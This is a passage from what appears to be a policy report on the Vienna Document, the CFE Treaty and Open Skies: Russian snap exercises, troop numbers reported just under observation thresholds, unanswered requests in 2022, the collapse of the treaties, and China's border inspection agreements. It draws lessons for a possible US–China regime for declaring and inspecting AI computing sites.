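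By June 2015, states had carried out 25 verification activities in Ukraine and 11 in Russia, according to OSCE (2015). They had also made 19 requests for consultations about unusual activity, including some from Russia to Ukraine. Schmidt notes that inspections indicated the large manoeuvres Russia was holding elsewhere at the same time were not directed against other countries. That was useful to Latvia, but inspectors learned much less about the dangerous areas, Crimea and the border.

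### Exercises without notice

Russia began holding large snap exercises in 2013, a year before it annexed Crimea. Anthony counts six that year and five in 2014, and the first was the largest of its kind in two decades. Russia's chief of general staff said there had been 24 by November 2017. NATO (2017) reports that some involved around 150,000 troops.

Russian officials said they were testing the results of military reforms begun after the 2008 war with Georgia, which had shown how slowly their forces reacted. This reason is plausible, and it is the one the exemption was written for. NATO complained that Russia had made "routine use" of the exemption. According to NATO StratCom COE's *Russian snap exercises in the High North*, the alliance regarded the increase as a breach of the spirit of the Document, which implies that it could not easily show a breach of the letter.

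The Document limits how often a state may hold its largest exercises, but it does not separately limit how many exercises a state may call without notice. After the first few of these, a neighbour could no longer tell from the lack of notice alone whether an exercise was a drill or the start of a real military operation.

### Large exercises reported as small ones

Russia's planned exercises raised a different problem. The Document counts troops together only if they exercise as a single activity under a single operational command. If a general divides 60,000 soldiers among several commands, each with its own scenario, every part might stay below 13,000, the number at which the host must invite observers.

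NATO's article compares the figures Russia's defence ministry announced with outside estimates. The last two rows of the table are Western exercises, for which Richter's *A Framework for Arms Control* compares notified and actual strength.

| Exercise | Troops announced or notified | Estimated or actual troops |
|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2009 (Russia) | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Zapad 2013 (Russia) | 11,920 | 90,000 |
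| Kavkaz 2016 (Russia) | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 (Russia and Belarus) | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |
| Aurora 2017 (Sweden) | 12,500 | 21,500 |
| Trident Juncture 2018 (NATO) | 37,000 | 50,000 |

Between 2008 and 2017 Russia held six of its yearly strategic exercises in its Western and Southern districts, which face Europe, and announced between 8,000 and 12,700 troops for each. For Vostok 2014, in the far east and outside the Document's zone, it announced 100,000. It is hard to see a military reason for exercises facing NATO to be an eighth the size of those facing the Pacific. After Zapad 2017, the commander of Russia's ground forces told the news agency TASS that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise".

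Zapad 2017 ran from 14 to 20 September. Officially, 10,200 troops took part in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, a combined total 300 below the threshold for inviting observers. Russia did not give notice of the exercise, arguing that too few of the troops were on its own territory. Poland's general staff estimated the total at 100,000, Lithuania at 140,000 and Ukraine at more than 240,000. Richter considers these figures vastly exaggerated, and Moscow later cited the exaggeration as proof that Western fears were unfounded. NATO replied that states should not have to estimate the size of one another's exercises.

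Richter disputes that the single-command rule is a loophole. He argues that a large country with many headquarters will have several exercises going on at once, and that all armed forces share the purpose of defence, so a shared purpose doesn't make separate drills one exercise. He adds that the Swedish exercise counted as fewer than 13,000 people, although 21,500 took part, because the rules focus on ground forces. He would widen the list of forces that count before lowering the thresholds. Schmidt, by contrast, says that countries misuse the rule when they treat simultaneous drills as separate exercises, though he notes that many do so.

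Both are probably right about the rule, but the Swedish case differs from the Russian ones in scale. Aurora was less than twice its notified size, while Kavkaz 2016 was estimated at almost ten times its announced size. NATO also notified Trident Juncture at 37,000 troops, well above the threshold, and observers attended.

### Failed attempts to update the text

After the 2011 revision, the OSCE had about 18 proposals for further changes, including lower thresholds and more inspections. OSCE staff noted that the thresholds still dated from 1992, when European armies were much larger. Russia had made several proposals of its own, but the United States and its allies showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the positions reversed. The Arms Control Association observes that both sides have wanted to modernise the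 Document, but at different times.

The members were due to reissue the Vienna Document in November 2016 but could not agree. A draft decision on military transparency also failed at a ministerial meeting in Milan in December 2018. An American official, quoted by the Security and Human Rights Monitor, said Russia had made clear that it "did not see a need for military transparency".

The German-led package of October 2019 was the largest attempt and also covered crisis measures. Georgia joined on the day Germany presented it, and it eventually had 33 co-sponsors, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Western states also wanted to cut the time a snap exercise can run without observers from 72 hours to 48, or to let observers come later instead.

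Russia had other reasons for refusing besides its complaint about NATO's containment policy. Richter writes that it suspected the changes would expose only Russian forces, and that the West wanted them as a substitute for new limits on conventional weapons. Shakirov adds that, from Russia's point of view, reissuing the Document would have falsely signalled that co-operation with the West was continuing. He suggests that Russia could ask in exchange for data on forces that rotate through other countries, measures covering navies, and inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe. The inspections are relevant to AI sites because they would have opened a protective system to a rival that suspected it of having another use. Russia feared that the bases' launchers could also fire attack missiles.

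The 2019 package would probably have made little difference in 2022. A government willing to suspend the old text would have suspended a stricter one too. The package would have helped mainly before then, because regular observation of snap exercises would have given neighbours a better idea of what a normal one looked like.

### The requests of 2021 and 2022

In April 2021 Russia quickly concentrated forces near Ukraine, saying it was reacting to events in eastern Ukraine and to Defender Europe 21, an American-led exercise. Several states asked for explanations under paragraph 16. Russia then pulled the additional troops back. In December, during another build-up, states tried the procedure again.

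In January 2022 Russia suspended its implementation of the entire Vienna Document, including inspections and evaluation visits, citing the pandemic. Many states had stopped hosting inspectors in 2020 for the same stated reason, so the excuse was not unusual. But Russia was also about to send thousands of troops into Belarus for a joint exercise, Union Resolve 2022, and four inspectors could presumably have travelled too.

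Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia questioned Belarus about the exercise in February. Belarus replied and took part in the discussions. Lithuania thanked it for its willingness to engage but called the answers unsatisfactory (OSCE, 2022). Russia's ambassador to Belarus, quoted in The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*, said the number of troops was within the Document's limits, "so there is nothing to worry about".

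On Friday 11 February Ukraine sent its own request to Russia. It asked for the aims, precise location and end date of the activity, the names, numbers and types of units, and their equipment. The 48-hour deadline for a reply was Sunday. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine requests meeting with Russia, Vienna Document participating states* (2022) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had failed to respond and asked for a meeting within another 48 hours. According to a Russian official's account in Embassy Life, Russia felt entitled to ignore a request that called Crimea "temporarily occupied", but did reply that it was not conducting any "unusual" activity in the sense of the Document. If that account is accurate, Russia met the deadline but answered none of the questions.

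On 15 February, the Russian delegation in Vienna called Ukraine's request for consultations groundless, because the exercises were scheduled, and said it would not attend (TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*). It missed the consultations on 16 February and a joint meeting of the OSCE's two main bodies on 18 February. On 24 February Russia invaded Ukraine, with some of its troops crossing from Belarus. In March Russia permanently abandoned the Document.

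### Whether the refusals were a warning

The procedure did not prevent the invasion of February 2022, but no exchange of information could have, because the invasion did not result from a misunderstanding. Schmidt had argued more generally after 2014 that arms control can clear up misunderstandings between states that want to avoid war, but cannot stop a state that is determined to use force. A fairer test of the procedure is whether other governments learned anything useful from the refusals.

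Schmidt describes non-compliance as a possible early-warning sign and regards the blocked road into Crimea as an example. But refusals are much more common than invasions. Up to the 2008 war in Georgia, states had used the procedure for unusual activity seven times, usually without getting a satisfactory answer. Russia refused consultations in April 2014, and the build-up of April 2021 ended in a withdrawal.

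A refusal to explain troop movements is a weaker warning when states with harmless plans also refuse often. As an invented example, suppose a neighbour puts the chance of attack at 20 per cent, and a state planning an attack would refuse to explain itself 95 per cent of the time. If states with harmless plans refuse half the time, a refusal raises the chance of attack to 32 per cent. If they refuse 10 per cent of the time, it raises the chance to 70 per cent. By 2022 Russia was much closer to the first case. Its years of harmless refusals had made the refusal before the invasion less informative, and the pandemic had made refusal ordinary for every state.

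Russia's refusal to give an end date was more telling. It said the exercises were scheduled, so it must have had a date, and sharing it would have done almost no harm if the troops were going home. A host that withholds harmless information that would reassure its neighbours is more suspicious than one that turns away inspectors, who might see something secret. An AI agreement could include a few questions that an honest owner can always answer, such as when a construction project will finish or when a borrowed air-defence battery will leave. A false date would be exposed when it passed.

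Co-operation can also mislead. Belarus responded under the Vienna Document, yet its territory became a launching point for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 1999 NATO let Russia and Belarus inspect its forces for signs of preparation for war over Kosovo, then fought that war. An inspection can show what is at a site that day, but it does not establish what the host intends to do.

A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. Before the 2008 war, an Open Skies flight in April and a CFE inspection in June indicated unusual military preparations in Georgia, but nobody took them seriously. Under Paragraph 16, a state that refuses faces only another meeting, which it can also skip. In an AI agreement, a state whose question about a site went unanswered could automatically get the right to one extra visit to that site. If the owner refused the visit as well, the others could suspend their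 own declarations. That would at least give a state with nothing to hide a stronger reason to answer, which would make refusals rarer and more informative.

### What still works

The Vienna Document remains in force as a political commitment among all 57 OSCE members. The German Federal Foreign Office reported in December 2025 that states in the rest of the OSCE area still carry out many of its measures, some under bilateral arrangements. Armenia and Azerbaijan implement it only to a limited extent. Graef (2025) ties the relevance of such measures to ending the war in Ukraine and sees the OSCE as a possible place to reconsider the rules on exercises.

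The inspections therefore continue mostly among governments that do not expect to fight each other. They keep inspectors trained and procedures working, which would be useful if Russia ever returned. But their limited reach is a discouraging precedent for AI, where only declarations between the leading rivals matter much.

### The same loopholes at an AI site

Russia's use of snap exercises suggests that the earlier rule for emergency air defence, with its extra visit after 30 days, is too weak. An owner could send the battery away on day 29 and bring it back a week later. The agreement should count the total days at each site over the year and limit how many sites can use the exemption at once, since a real threat might cover a region but would rarely cover all 40 sites in the same month. If more than ten sites claimed an emergency together, the state should have to explain why to all the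 parties. The movements that an exercise apparently hid in 2014 are another reason to limit the exemption to air defence.

Splitting could be easier with computers than with soldiers. Suppose states must declare sites that draw at least 100 megawatts. A company could build 12 sites of 90 megawatts, each with its own subsidiary and substation, and connect them by optical fibre. Together they would draw more power than the example campus, but none would have to be declared. A state might also split a campus for innocent reasons. Emirati officials were reportedly considering splitting their big campus so that one attack could not destroy it. Rivals could not tell from a map whether sites had been split for protection or to avoid declaring them.

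Richter's advice to widen what counts for exercises also applies to AI sites. Sites should count together if they have the same owner or main customer, or if a dedicated network joins them. The state could also report the number and combined power of its AI sites below the threshold, without saying where they are. Rivals could compare the total with chip sales and electricity data. Satellites could not enforce the threshold precisely, because with an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, a site that appears to draw 90 megawatts could draw anything from 64 to 126. But if a dozen sites all appeared to fall just short of 100 megawatts, other states would have reason to ask about them, just as they had reason to ask about a decade of exercises just short of 13,000 troops.

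A pandemic can be a real reason to keep visitors out, so an AI agreement can't abolish force majeure. But Russia's claim covered the whole country, had no end date and didn't require Russia to offer a substitute for visits. Under a better clause, each claim would cover one site and expire after a week unless the owner renewed it with fresh reasons. The owner would also have to provide a substitute that needs no travel, such as a live video tour along a route the visitors choose, or readings from the electricity meters. A site that still admits construction crews and chip suppliers can also admit three inspectors who follow the same health rules, so refusing them would suggest bad faith.

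The last loophole is the host's power to put places off limits. Crimea has been outside the system since March 2014 because members disagree about whose territory it is. Richter describes similar failures in Abkhazia, South Ossetia and northern Cyprus, where one authority or another withheld consent. Ukraine's voluntary visits had a related weakness, because a host can choose whom it invites. Its later invitations, which were outside the quota, allowed it to exclude Russian inspectors, which was understandable in the circumstances. An AI owner could likewise exclude the rival that most needed to inspect its site.

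At an AI site the obstacle is more likely to be a company, or a ministry that classifies part of the campus as a military installation. The agreement should make the state that lists a site responsible for access to it, so that a refusal by the operator counts as a refusal by the government. Some closed areas are unavoidable, and the parties could agree in advance on how to count them. The most practical rule would treat any closed building as a protected computing hall using as much power as its cables can carry. If the owner of the example campus had declared 200 megawatts under concrete and then closed a building with a 150-megawatt supply, the protected share of the campus would rise from 20 to 35 per cent, above the quarter it had declared. The owner could accept the higher figure or open the building to show that it held something else.

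## How the CFE Treaty and Open Skies collapsed, and why

The CFE Treaty began to collapse several years before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, although that date does fit the decline of the Vienna Document. Russia stopped sending detailed CFE data and receiving inspectors in December 2007, because of a dispute that went back to 1999. Open Skies lasted longer, and the United States was the first to leave it, in 2020.

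### The CFE Treaty from 1992 to 2023

The CFE Treaty was already out of date when it took effect in November 1992. Its limits treated NATO and the Warsaw Pact as two equal groups, but the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. According to Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, Russia and Ukraine particularly disliked the "flank" limits on weapons in the border areas of the Soviet Union, Türkiye and Norway, because these now restricted where the two new states could move their own troops. *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) adds that from 1994 Russia, at war in Chechnya, kept more heavy weapons in the Caucasus than the treaty permitted. In 1996 members redrew the flank boundaries but kept the numerical limits.

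In December 1996 NATO decided to invite new members, including former Warsaw Pact states, which made the treaty's two groups of states make even less sense. The treaty's members therefore adopted a revised version in Istanbul in November 1999. It gave each state its own ceiling, let any OSCE member join, and normally required a host's consent before another country could station forces there. At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its remaining troops from Moldova and Georgia. That promise was politically binding but was not in the treaty text.

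Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine ratified the revised treaty, although Ukraine never deposited its ratification documents. NATO governments refused to ratify until Russia kept its Istanbul promise. Russia cut its munitions stocks in Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but the breakaway regions of Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Trans-Dniester remained unsettled. Russia argued that ratification should not depend on the promise. But NATO's condition had a basis in the revised treaty, since host consent to foreign forces was one of the principles it introduced.

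The delay disadvantaged Russia because the original treaty had no way for new states to join, so no CFE limit applied to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia when they entered NATO in 2004. At an emergency conference in June 2007, Russia made six demands, including lower totals for NATO and at least temporary application of the revised treaty. None won full support. The following month, President Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in the treaty, and the suspension took effect 150 days later, on 12 December.

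The CFE Treaty allowed withdrawal on 150 days' notice, but Russia suspended its participation instead. The American Society of International Law's note *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* records that the "exceptional circumstances" Russia cited included NATO's growth and American forces in Bulgaria and Romania. An American official later said the suspension had no valid legal basis. In a statement that the United Nations circulated, Russia said that no limits would bind it during the suspension and that the actual number of its weapons would depend on other countries' restraint. It continued to send overall totals of its weapons as a sign of goodwill.

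NATO members offered a package of concessions in 2007, after Putin's announcement. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 ended any discussion of bringing the revised treaty into force. Talks in 2010 and 2011 again failed over Georgia and Moldova. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped carrying out their obligations towards Russia but continued to apply the treaty to the other parties.

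Russia kept attending the treaty's consultative group until March 2015. World Politics Review's *After Russia’s Exit, Time for West to Close the Book* called Russia's departure mostly symbolic, which seems right, since by then it had not shared detailed data for more than seven years. In June 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal, citing NATO's enlargement, the unratified revision of the treaty and arms transfers. It left on 7 November, and NATO members announced their own suspension that day.

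Some Western analysts thought NATO should keep the treaty going. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why the West Should Stick with Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2023) argued for this but accepted that the treaty's ceilings were outdated. Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Allies Ponder the Future of the CFE Treaty*, pointed out that if the treaty ended, NATO would lose verifiable information about the forces of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Moldova.

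The United States justified suspending the CFE Treaty by citing a "fundamental change of circumstances" (Sullivan (2023), *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Suspension, unlike withdrawal, allows a state to return, and several allies called their decision reversible. Just Security's *The CFE Treaty’s Demise and the OSCE* calls that reversibility largely theoretical, because those allies would return only if Russia did or the war ended. Belarus later suspended the treaty too, according to NEXTA's *Belarus suspends treaty on armies in Europe*.

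### The quarrels over Open Skies flights

The first serious Open Skies dispute began in 2010, when Russia closed a strip of its territory along the border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia to flights. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of a state that is not a member. Russia had recognised the two regions as independent states after the 2008 war, so it said the rule applied. Other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, a member, and could not accept the closure without seeming to accept Russia's view of the border. Georgia banned Russian flights from 2012.

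Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* describes how a dispute between Georgia and Russia stopped regular quota flights for all 34 members in 2018. Members had to agree each year on who would fly over whom, and the dispute blocked that agreement.

Russia's second restriction concerned Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 it limited flights there to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish crew had endangered civil aviation that April. The Polish flight had covered 1,500 kilometres, according to Sokov's *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Kaliningrad is only about 200 kilometres across, so a crew could still cross it twice, but other states said the limit broke the treaty and reduced their view of an important military area.

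In 2017 the United States responded by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight accommodation at two air bases. Russia then let American aircraft use fewer of its airfields. In 2019 Russia refused part of a joint Canadian and American flight over a large exercise, citing air safety, and said the Americans had turned down another slot.

The United States and Russia also argued about cameras. Open Skies set the same resolution limit for film and digital sensors, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the switch from film added no capability. American military chiefs were still worried, and in 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and critical infrastructure. Congress had already begun to restrict money for the treaty and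 limit what new equipment the administration could approve. The United States did not approve Russia's new aircraft with digital sensors until early 2019.

American crews were flying old aircraft with wet-film cameras, and in 2017 they completed only 64 per cent of their scheduled flights over Russia. Defence Secretary James Mattis wrote in May 2018 that the Open Skies Treaty was still in America's best interests and asked for better aircraft, but he left office soon afterwards.

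### Two withdrawals in thirteen months

On 21 May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia had "weaponized" the treaty by using its images to choose targets for precision missiles. The required six months' notice expired on 22 November, after Joe Biden had won the presidential election but before he took office. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that senior Democrats in Congress said the administration had broken a law requiring it to give Congress 120 days' warning. A former Canadian negotiator suggested that the other members stop the treaty's clock at one minute to midnight on 21 November so that Biden could cancel the withdrawal. Diplomats reportedly discussed the idea in Vienna, but it was not adopted.

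Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the images to Washington. Russia asked the remaining members for two written guarantees: that they would not share images of Russia with the United States, and that they would let it fly over American bases in Europe. The second demand had a precedent, as a Russian crew had flown over Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, that August (Reif and Bugos 2020, *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*).

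On 22 December 2020 Russia demanded the guarantees in legally binding form by 1 January. Sixteen European states refused but remained willing to discuss the matter in the treaty's commission. Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, reports that Russia had also introduced quarantine rules that effectively ruled out flights over its territory. Russian officials said they might reconsider if the United States returned. Biden had condemned the US withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 he decided against rejoining, partly because it might "send the wrong message" about Russian violations. Russia left on 18 December 2021.

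Sokov finds Russia's demand about images weak because the treaty already restricted them to members, and a written promise could not have stopped an ally determined to share them. But Russia's concern was reasonable, and it would be serious in an AI agreement. If China let British inspectors into its AI sites, for example, it would have to assume that American officials might read their notes.

### What remains of them in 2026

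The OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page lists 32 remaining members, including Belarus and Ukraine. Belarusian officials say that the two withdrawals cut the area the treaty covers by 80 per cent. Belarus has no observation aircraft of its own and used to fly with Russian ones. According to BelTA's *MFA* (2025), Belarus asked Germany and Romania about using one of theirs, and they replied that talks were impossible in the circumstances.

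Members of the Open Skies Treaty still meet, hold review conferences (the fifth was in October 2025) and conduct flights. A German government report published by the Bundestag shows that Germany led eight observation flights in 2025 and joined four others. Seven of the eight were over NATO members, including Norway, Portugal and Canada, and one was over Georgia. Graef wrote in 2021 that NATO members did not conduct flights over each other. Now most of their flights are over other members, which keeps crews trained but provides little information that members could not get by asking each other.

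The CFE Treaty survives in a similar form. In 2025, Germany carried out four CFE-style inspections and hosted five, all under bilateral arrangements meant to preserve inspectors' skills. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) suggests that the treaty's definitions and procedures could still help shape a ceasefire in Ukraine.

### Seven explanations for three failures

Analysts and governments have offered at least seven explanations. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each one fits each instrument.

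| Explanation | CFE Treaty | Open Skies | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian non-compliance | Strong: no detailed data from 2007 | Partial: real restrictions, but most members would have lived with them | Strong: exercises reported just under the threshold, questions unanswered |
| A design for two blocs | Strong: limits by alliance | Weak: states flew in their own right | Weak: no blocs |
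| NATO enlargement | Partial: upset the balance of limits | Weak: nothing to balance | Weak: nothing to balance |
| Disputed territory | Strong: blocked the revision | Partial: grounded flights for a year | Partial: closed Crimea |
| Unequal benefit from satellites | Weak | Strong for the American exit | Weak |
| No penalty for breach | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Bad relations | Partial: trouble began in calmer years | Partial | Strong from 2014 |

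The collapse of the CFE Treaty therefore has the most causes, and that of Open Skies has the least obvious one. No single explanation works well for all three, which is a reason to distrust any account that relies on one cause.

### Russian non-compliance

The American government and NATO blame Russia. NATO's statement of November 2023 accuses it of disregarding reciprocity, verification and host consent, among other principles. There is good evidence against Russia on the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document. It exceeded the flank limits in the 1990s, kept troops in Moldova and Georgia, and withheld data for fifteen years.

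Russian noncompliance is a much weaker explanation for the collapse of Open Skies. From 2005 to 2017, the State Department's unclassified reports raised serious concerns about Russia but did not formally find it in violation. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration fully drafted, did. By then, the main Russian restrictions were four and eight years old, and none of the other members thought them bad enough to endanger the treaty. Some restrictions, such as an altitude limit over Chechnya, had already ended. Türkiye also restricted flights over Cyprus, and no member left the treaty in response.

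Sokov argues that Washington dealt with Moscow by ultimatum, expecting it to accept every American interpretation while dismissing its complaints. This is the strongest case against blaming Russia alone, but it is a little generous to Moscow. Russia's main concession on Kaliningrad was to allow a 505-kilometre flight in February 2020, five kilometres over the limit it had set. That came months after reports that Washington had decided to leave the Open Skies Treaty.

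Rival AI powers could easily repeat this pattern. A host might shorten a visit for fire safety or close a road for repairs, and each reason would be hard to disprove. An agreement could judge such restrictions by whether inspectors can still check what they came to check. A crew limited to 500 kilometres of flight over Kaliningrad could still photograph much of it. But if the owner of the example campus kept inspectors away from the transformers, they could not check the share of power under concrete. That restriction should count as a breach even if the host has a good excuse.

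### Two blocs and a growing NATO

Graef stresses that the European instruments were built to confirm the military order of the 1990s and adjust it gradually, and that they lost their importance once Russia and the West could not agree on Russia's place in Europe. The CFE Treaty suffered most because its limits depended on alliance membership, and in 2023 it still counted Poland, Romania and Bulgaria in the same group as Russia.

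In 1999 the members of the CFE Treaty agreed on how to repair its two-bloc design, but they never brought the changes into force. The Vienna Document and Open Skies also broke down, although neither divided states into two blocs.

The Russian government says NATO enlargement made the CFE Treaty untenable. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in May 2023 that Finland's accession to NATO, and the prospect of American troops there, had made it impossible for Russia to stay in the treaty. Two American outlets share part of this view. Responsible Statecraft (2022) blames the failure to build an inclusive security system and says few in the West cared. The National Interest's *Remember the CFE Treaty?* says Russia discarded the treaty "with help from NATO".

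NATO's enlargement upset the original limits, and Russia had a fair complaint that four new members had no ceilings at all. But Russia completed its ratification of the revised treaty in July 2004, a few months after those four had joined, so it evidently thought then that the revised treaty could accommodate them. Finland's accession cannot explain Russia's suspension of the treaty, which had begun more than fifteen years earlier. NATO's growth also did not breach the ceilings in practice. Graef told Rosa Hernández in 2023 that the ceilings were still far above the number of weapons states actually had, though Poland might become an exception.

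For AI, the closest equivalent of NATO enlargement would be building computing sites in allied countries. If the United States declared 40 sites at home while American companies built ten more in the Gulf, China could reasonably say the list was incomplete. Listing sites by the operator's home state as well as by location would deal with this. An agreement without ceilings would also need less rebalancing when a country gained an ally.

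An outdated design would be a worse problem for AI. The CFE Treaty took two years to enter into force after it was signed. If chips became twice as efficient in that time, a threshold of 100 megawatts would let an undeclared site hold twice the computing the negotiators intended. The Open Skies commission is a better model for small changes. It has adopted more than 90 decisions, and its members agreed to switch to digital cameras without rewriting the treaty. But it works by consensus, so any member can block a change.

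### Disputes over whose territory it is

Sokov describes Open Skies as a hostage to larger conflicts, and the same is true of the CFE revision. Neither side could compromise without giving up something it valued far more than the agreement. The problem will probably return after the war in Ukraine. Zagorski (2024) assumes that after a ceasefire, Russia and Ukraine would each claim that the other occupies its land, so inspectors would again need permission from two governments to visit one place.

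But territorial disputes do not always destroy an agreement. Open Skies survived the ongoing dispute between Greece and Türkiye over Cyprus. In 2018 Russia briefly allowed flights along the disputed Georgian border and did not ask to fly over Georgia, which suggests that the two sides could have lived with their disagreement if the treaty had mattered more to them.

The United States and China do not claim each other's land, so most of their AI sites would not raise this problem, but Taiwan would. If each party had to declare the sites "on its territory", Beijing might list Taiwanese data centres, and Washington could not accept the list without appearing to endorse China's claim to Taiwan. It would be simpler to leave Taiwan out, which would leave a gap in coverage, or to add a clause saying that no declaration affects anyone's territorial claims. The 2018 stoppage also suggests that the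 previous year's allocation of inspections should continue if the parties cannot agree on a new one.

### Unequal benefit

American critics of Open Skies said that Russia gained more from it, because Russia's satellites were weaker and its crews could photograph American infrastructure. But between 2002 and its withdrawal, the United States made 181 flights over Russia and Belarus, while Russia made 77 over the United States. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2021 that Russia's cameras also had to stay within the treaty's limits.

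American indifference is a better explanation. The United States could observe Russia by satellite, so it had little to lose by leaving Open Skies and little reason to pay for new aircraft. Sokov traces this attitude to the George W. Bush administration, which he says preferred having no limits on Russia to accepting limits on itself. He also argues that as the fear of war faded, presidents stopped using their influence to support arms control, which left its opponents in Congress free to act. Experts who spoke to TIME similarly recalled that the treaties lost public attention after the Cold War.

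By 2020, however, the United States had lived with this inequality for 28 years, so unequal benefit may have made the treaty easy to leave without causing the US withdrawal. It explains Russia's exit better, because after the United States left in November 2020, Russia would have had to give information about itself while receiving none about the United States.

This explanation applies strongly to AI, although the advantage would have a different source. The United States and China both have excellent satellites, but American companies announce their campuses, apply for public permits and attract local reporters, so Chinese analysts can already learn a lot about them. Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from an equal exchange of declarations. American officials might welcome that, but Chinese officials would want something extra in return, such as more visits. The balance could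 also change quickly if one side pulled ahead in AI and decided that it had more to hide.

### No penalty for breach

None of the three instruments gave anyone the power to punish a state that broke the rules. As a last resort, the other states could stop following the rules themselves. NATO said in its statement on the CFE Treaty that it would be "unsustainable" for allies to follow the rules while Russia did not.

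Retaliation worked poorly under both treaties. NATO members took almost four years to respond formally to Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty, and then withheld the data and inspections Russia had already chosen to give up. Under Open Skies, each American restriction brought a Russian one. The United States lost its right to fly over Russia when it left the treaty, and its allies lost theirs a year later.

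A formal penalty probably would not have changed much. Western economic sanctions after the annexation of Crimea were far heavier than anything an arms-control treaty would contain, yet Russia did not return to the CFE Treaty. Agreements without penalties can also last. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* credits Washington and Moscow with more than five decades of largely successful nuclear co-operation, which survived periods of friction at key moments.

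Nobody could impose a penalty on the United States or China either, so an AI agreement would have the same weakness. It would also need a much faster response, because one that takes four years is useless against a breakout that takes months. The extra visits proposed earlier for unanswered questions are a better response because they give the injured side more information instead of less.

The rules for leaving need the same care, because a state could give notice and then use the notice period to prepare in private, as Russia's quarantine rules effectively allowed in 2021. Inspections of AI sites should continue until the last day of the notice period, and each party should have the right to extra ones. If the departing state refuses, its rivals at least learn early that something is wrong.

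### Whether good relations have to come first

The last explanation is the most discouraging for using these tools at AI sites. On this view, states open their bases to each other when they already get on and stop when they do not, so transparency results from trust and cannot produce it. Graef's history comes close to this view, and the German flights of 2025 are a fair illustration of it.

Defence-in-Depth's *Conventional Arms Control after Ukraine* (2015) asks what hope there could be for agreements like the CFE Treaty in wartime if the treaty could not work in the relatively stable early 2000s. This suggests that calm relations were not enough to sustain it. The members had their best chance to save the treaty in those years, but they failed to do so because of a dispute over a few garrisons in Moldova and Georgia.

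Other writers think that agreements themselves can improve relations. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture after the Russo-Ukraine War* argues that conventional arms control has reduced tension in Europe for a century. *The National Interest* claims that a working CFE Treaty would have exposed Russia's build-up around Ukraine and offered a way to defuse the crisis. That is hard to believe, because everybody could see the build-up in satellite pictures by the winter of 2021, and Russia had ample opportunity to talk.

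Sokov's view fits the evidence best. He writes that arms control is co-operation between adversaries to prevent war, so it needs a shared fear of war more than friendship. For example, the two Cold War blocs agreed to the Stockholm Document in 1986, while their armies still faced each other across Germany. Fear of war declined after 1991, and governments stopped defending the agreements before relations became openly hostile.

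If that is right, the United States and China could declare how they protect their AI sites without first trusting each other. But both would have to believe that misinterpreting a bunker could start a war, and that this risk was worse than letting a rival know how much diesel a campus keeps. A government that expects to win the AI race outright, or thinks nobody would dare attack it, has little reason to believe either.

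## China's experience with notifications and border inspections

Any scheme for AI sites would have to include China, because the United States and China lead the field. China never joined the Vienna Document, the CFE Treaty or Open Skies, but it has accepted foreign inspectors on its northern and western borders for more than two decades. Sputnik's *中哈吉俄塔五国完成本年度边境裁军履约视察* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 a team of nine from Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan crossed into north-east China to inspect a local army command at Jixi.

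China's arrangements with the United States are much more limited. They consist of voluntary notices and regular talks, which China has broken off more than once.

### The Shanghai and Moscow agreements

China and the Soviet Union began negotiating troop cuts along their border in November 1989, a few months after repairing their relations. When the Soviet Union broke up, China continued the talks with the four new states on its border. The five governments signed one agreement on confidence-building in Shanghai in April 1996 and another on troop reductions in Moscow a year later. The four former Soviet states act as a single "Joint Party", so the agreements work like a bilateral deal, and no third country can use up the inspection quota.

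Both agreements cover a zone 100 kilometres deep on each side of the border. The 1996 agreement, which the five governments sent to the UN (UN General Assembly, *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan*, 1996), requires each side to report its troops and main weapons in the zone. The report is due by 15 December and gives figures as of the following 1 January, the same dates as in the Vienna Document.

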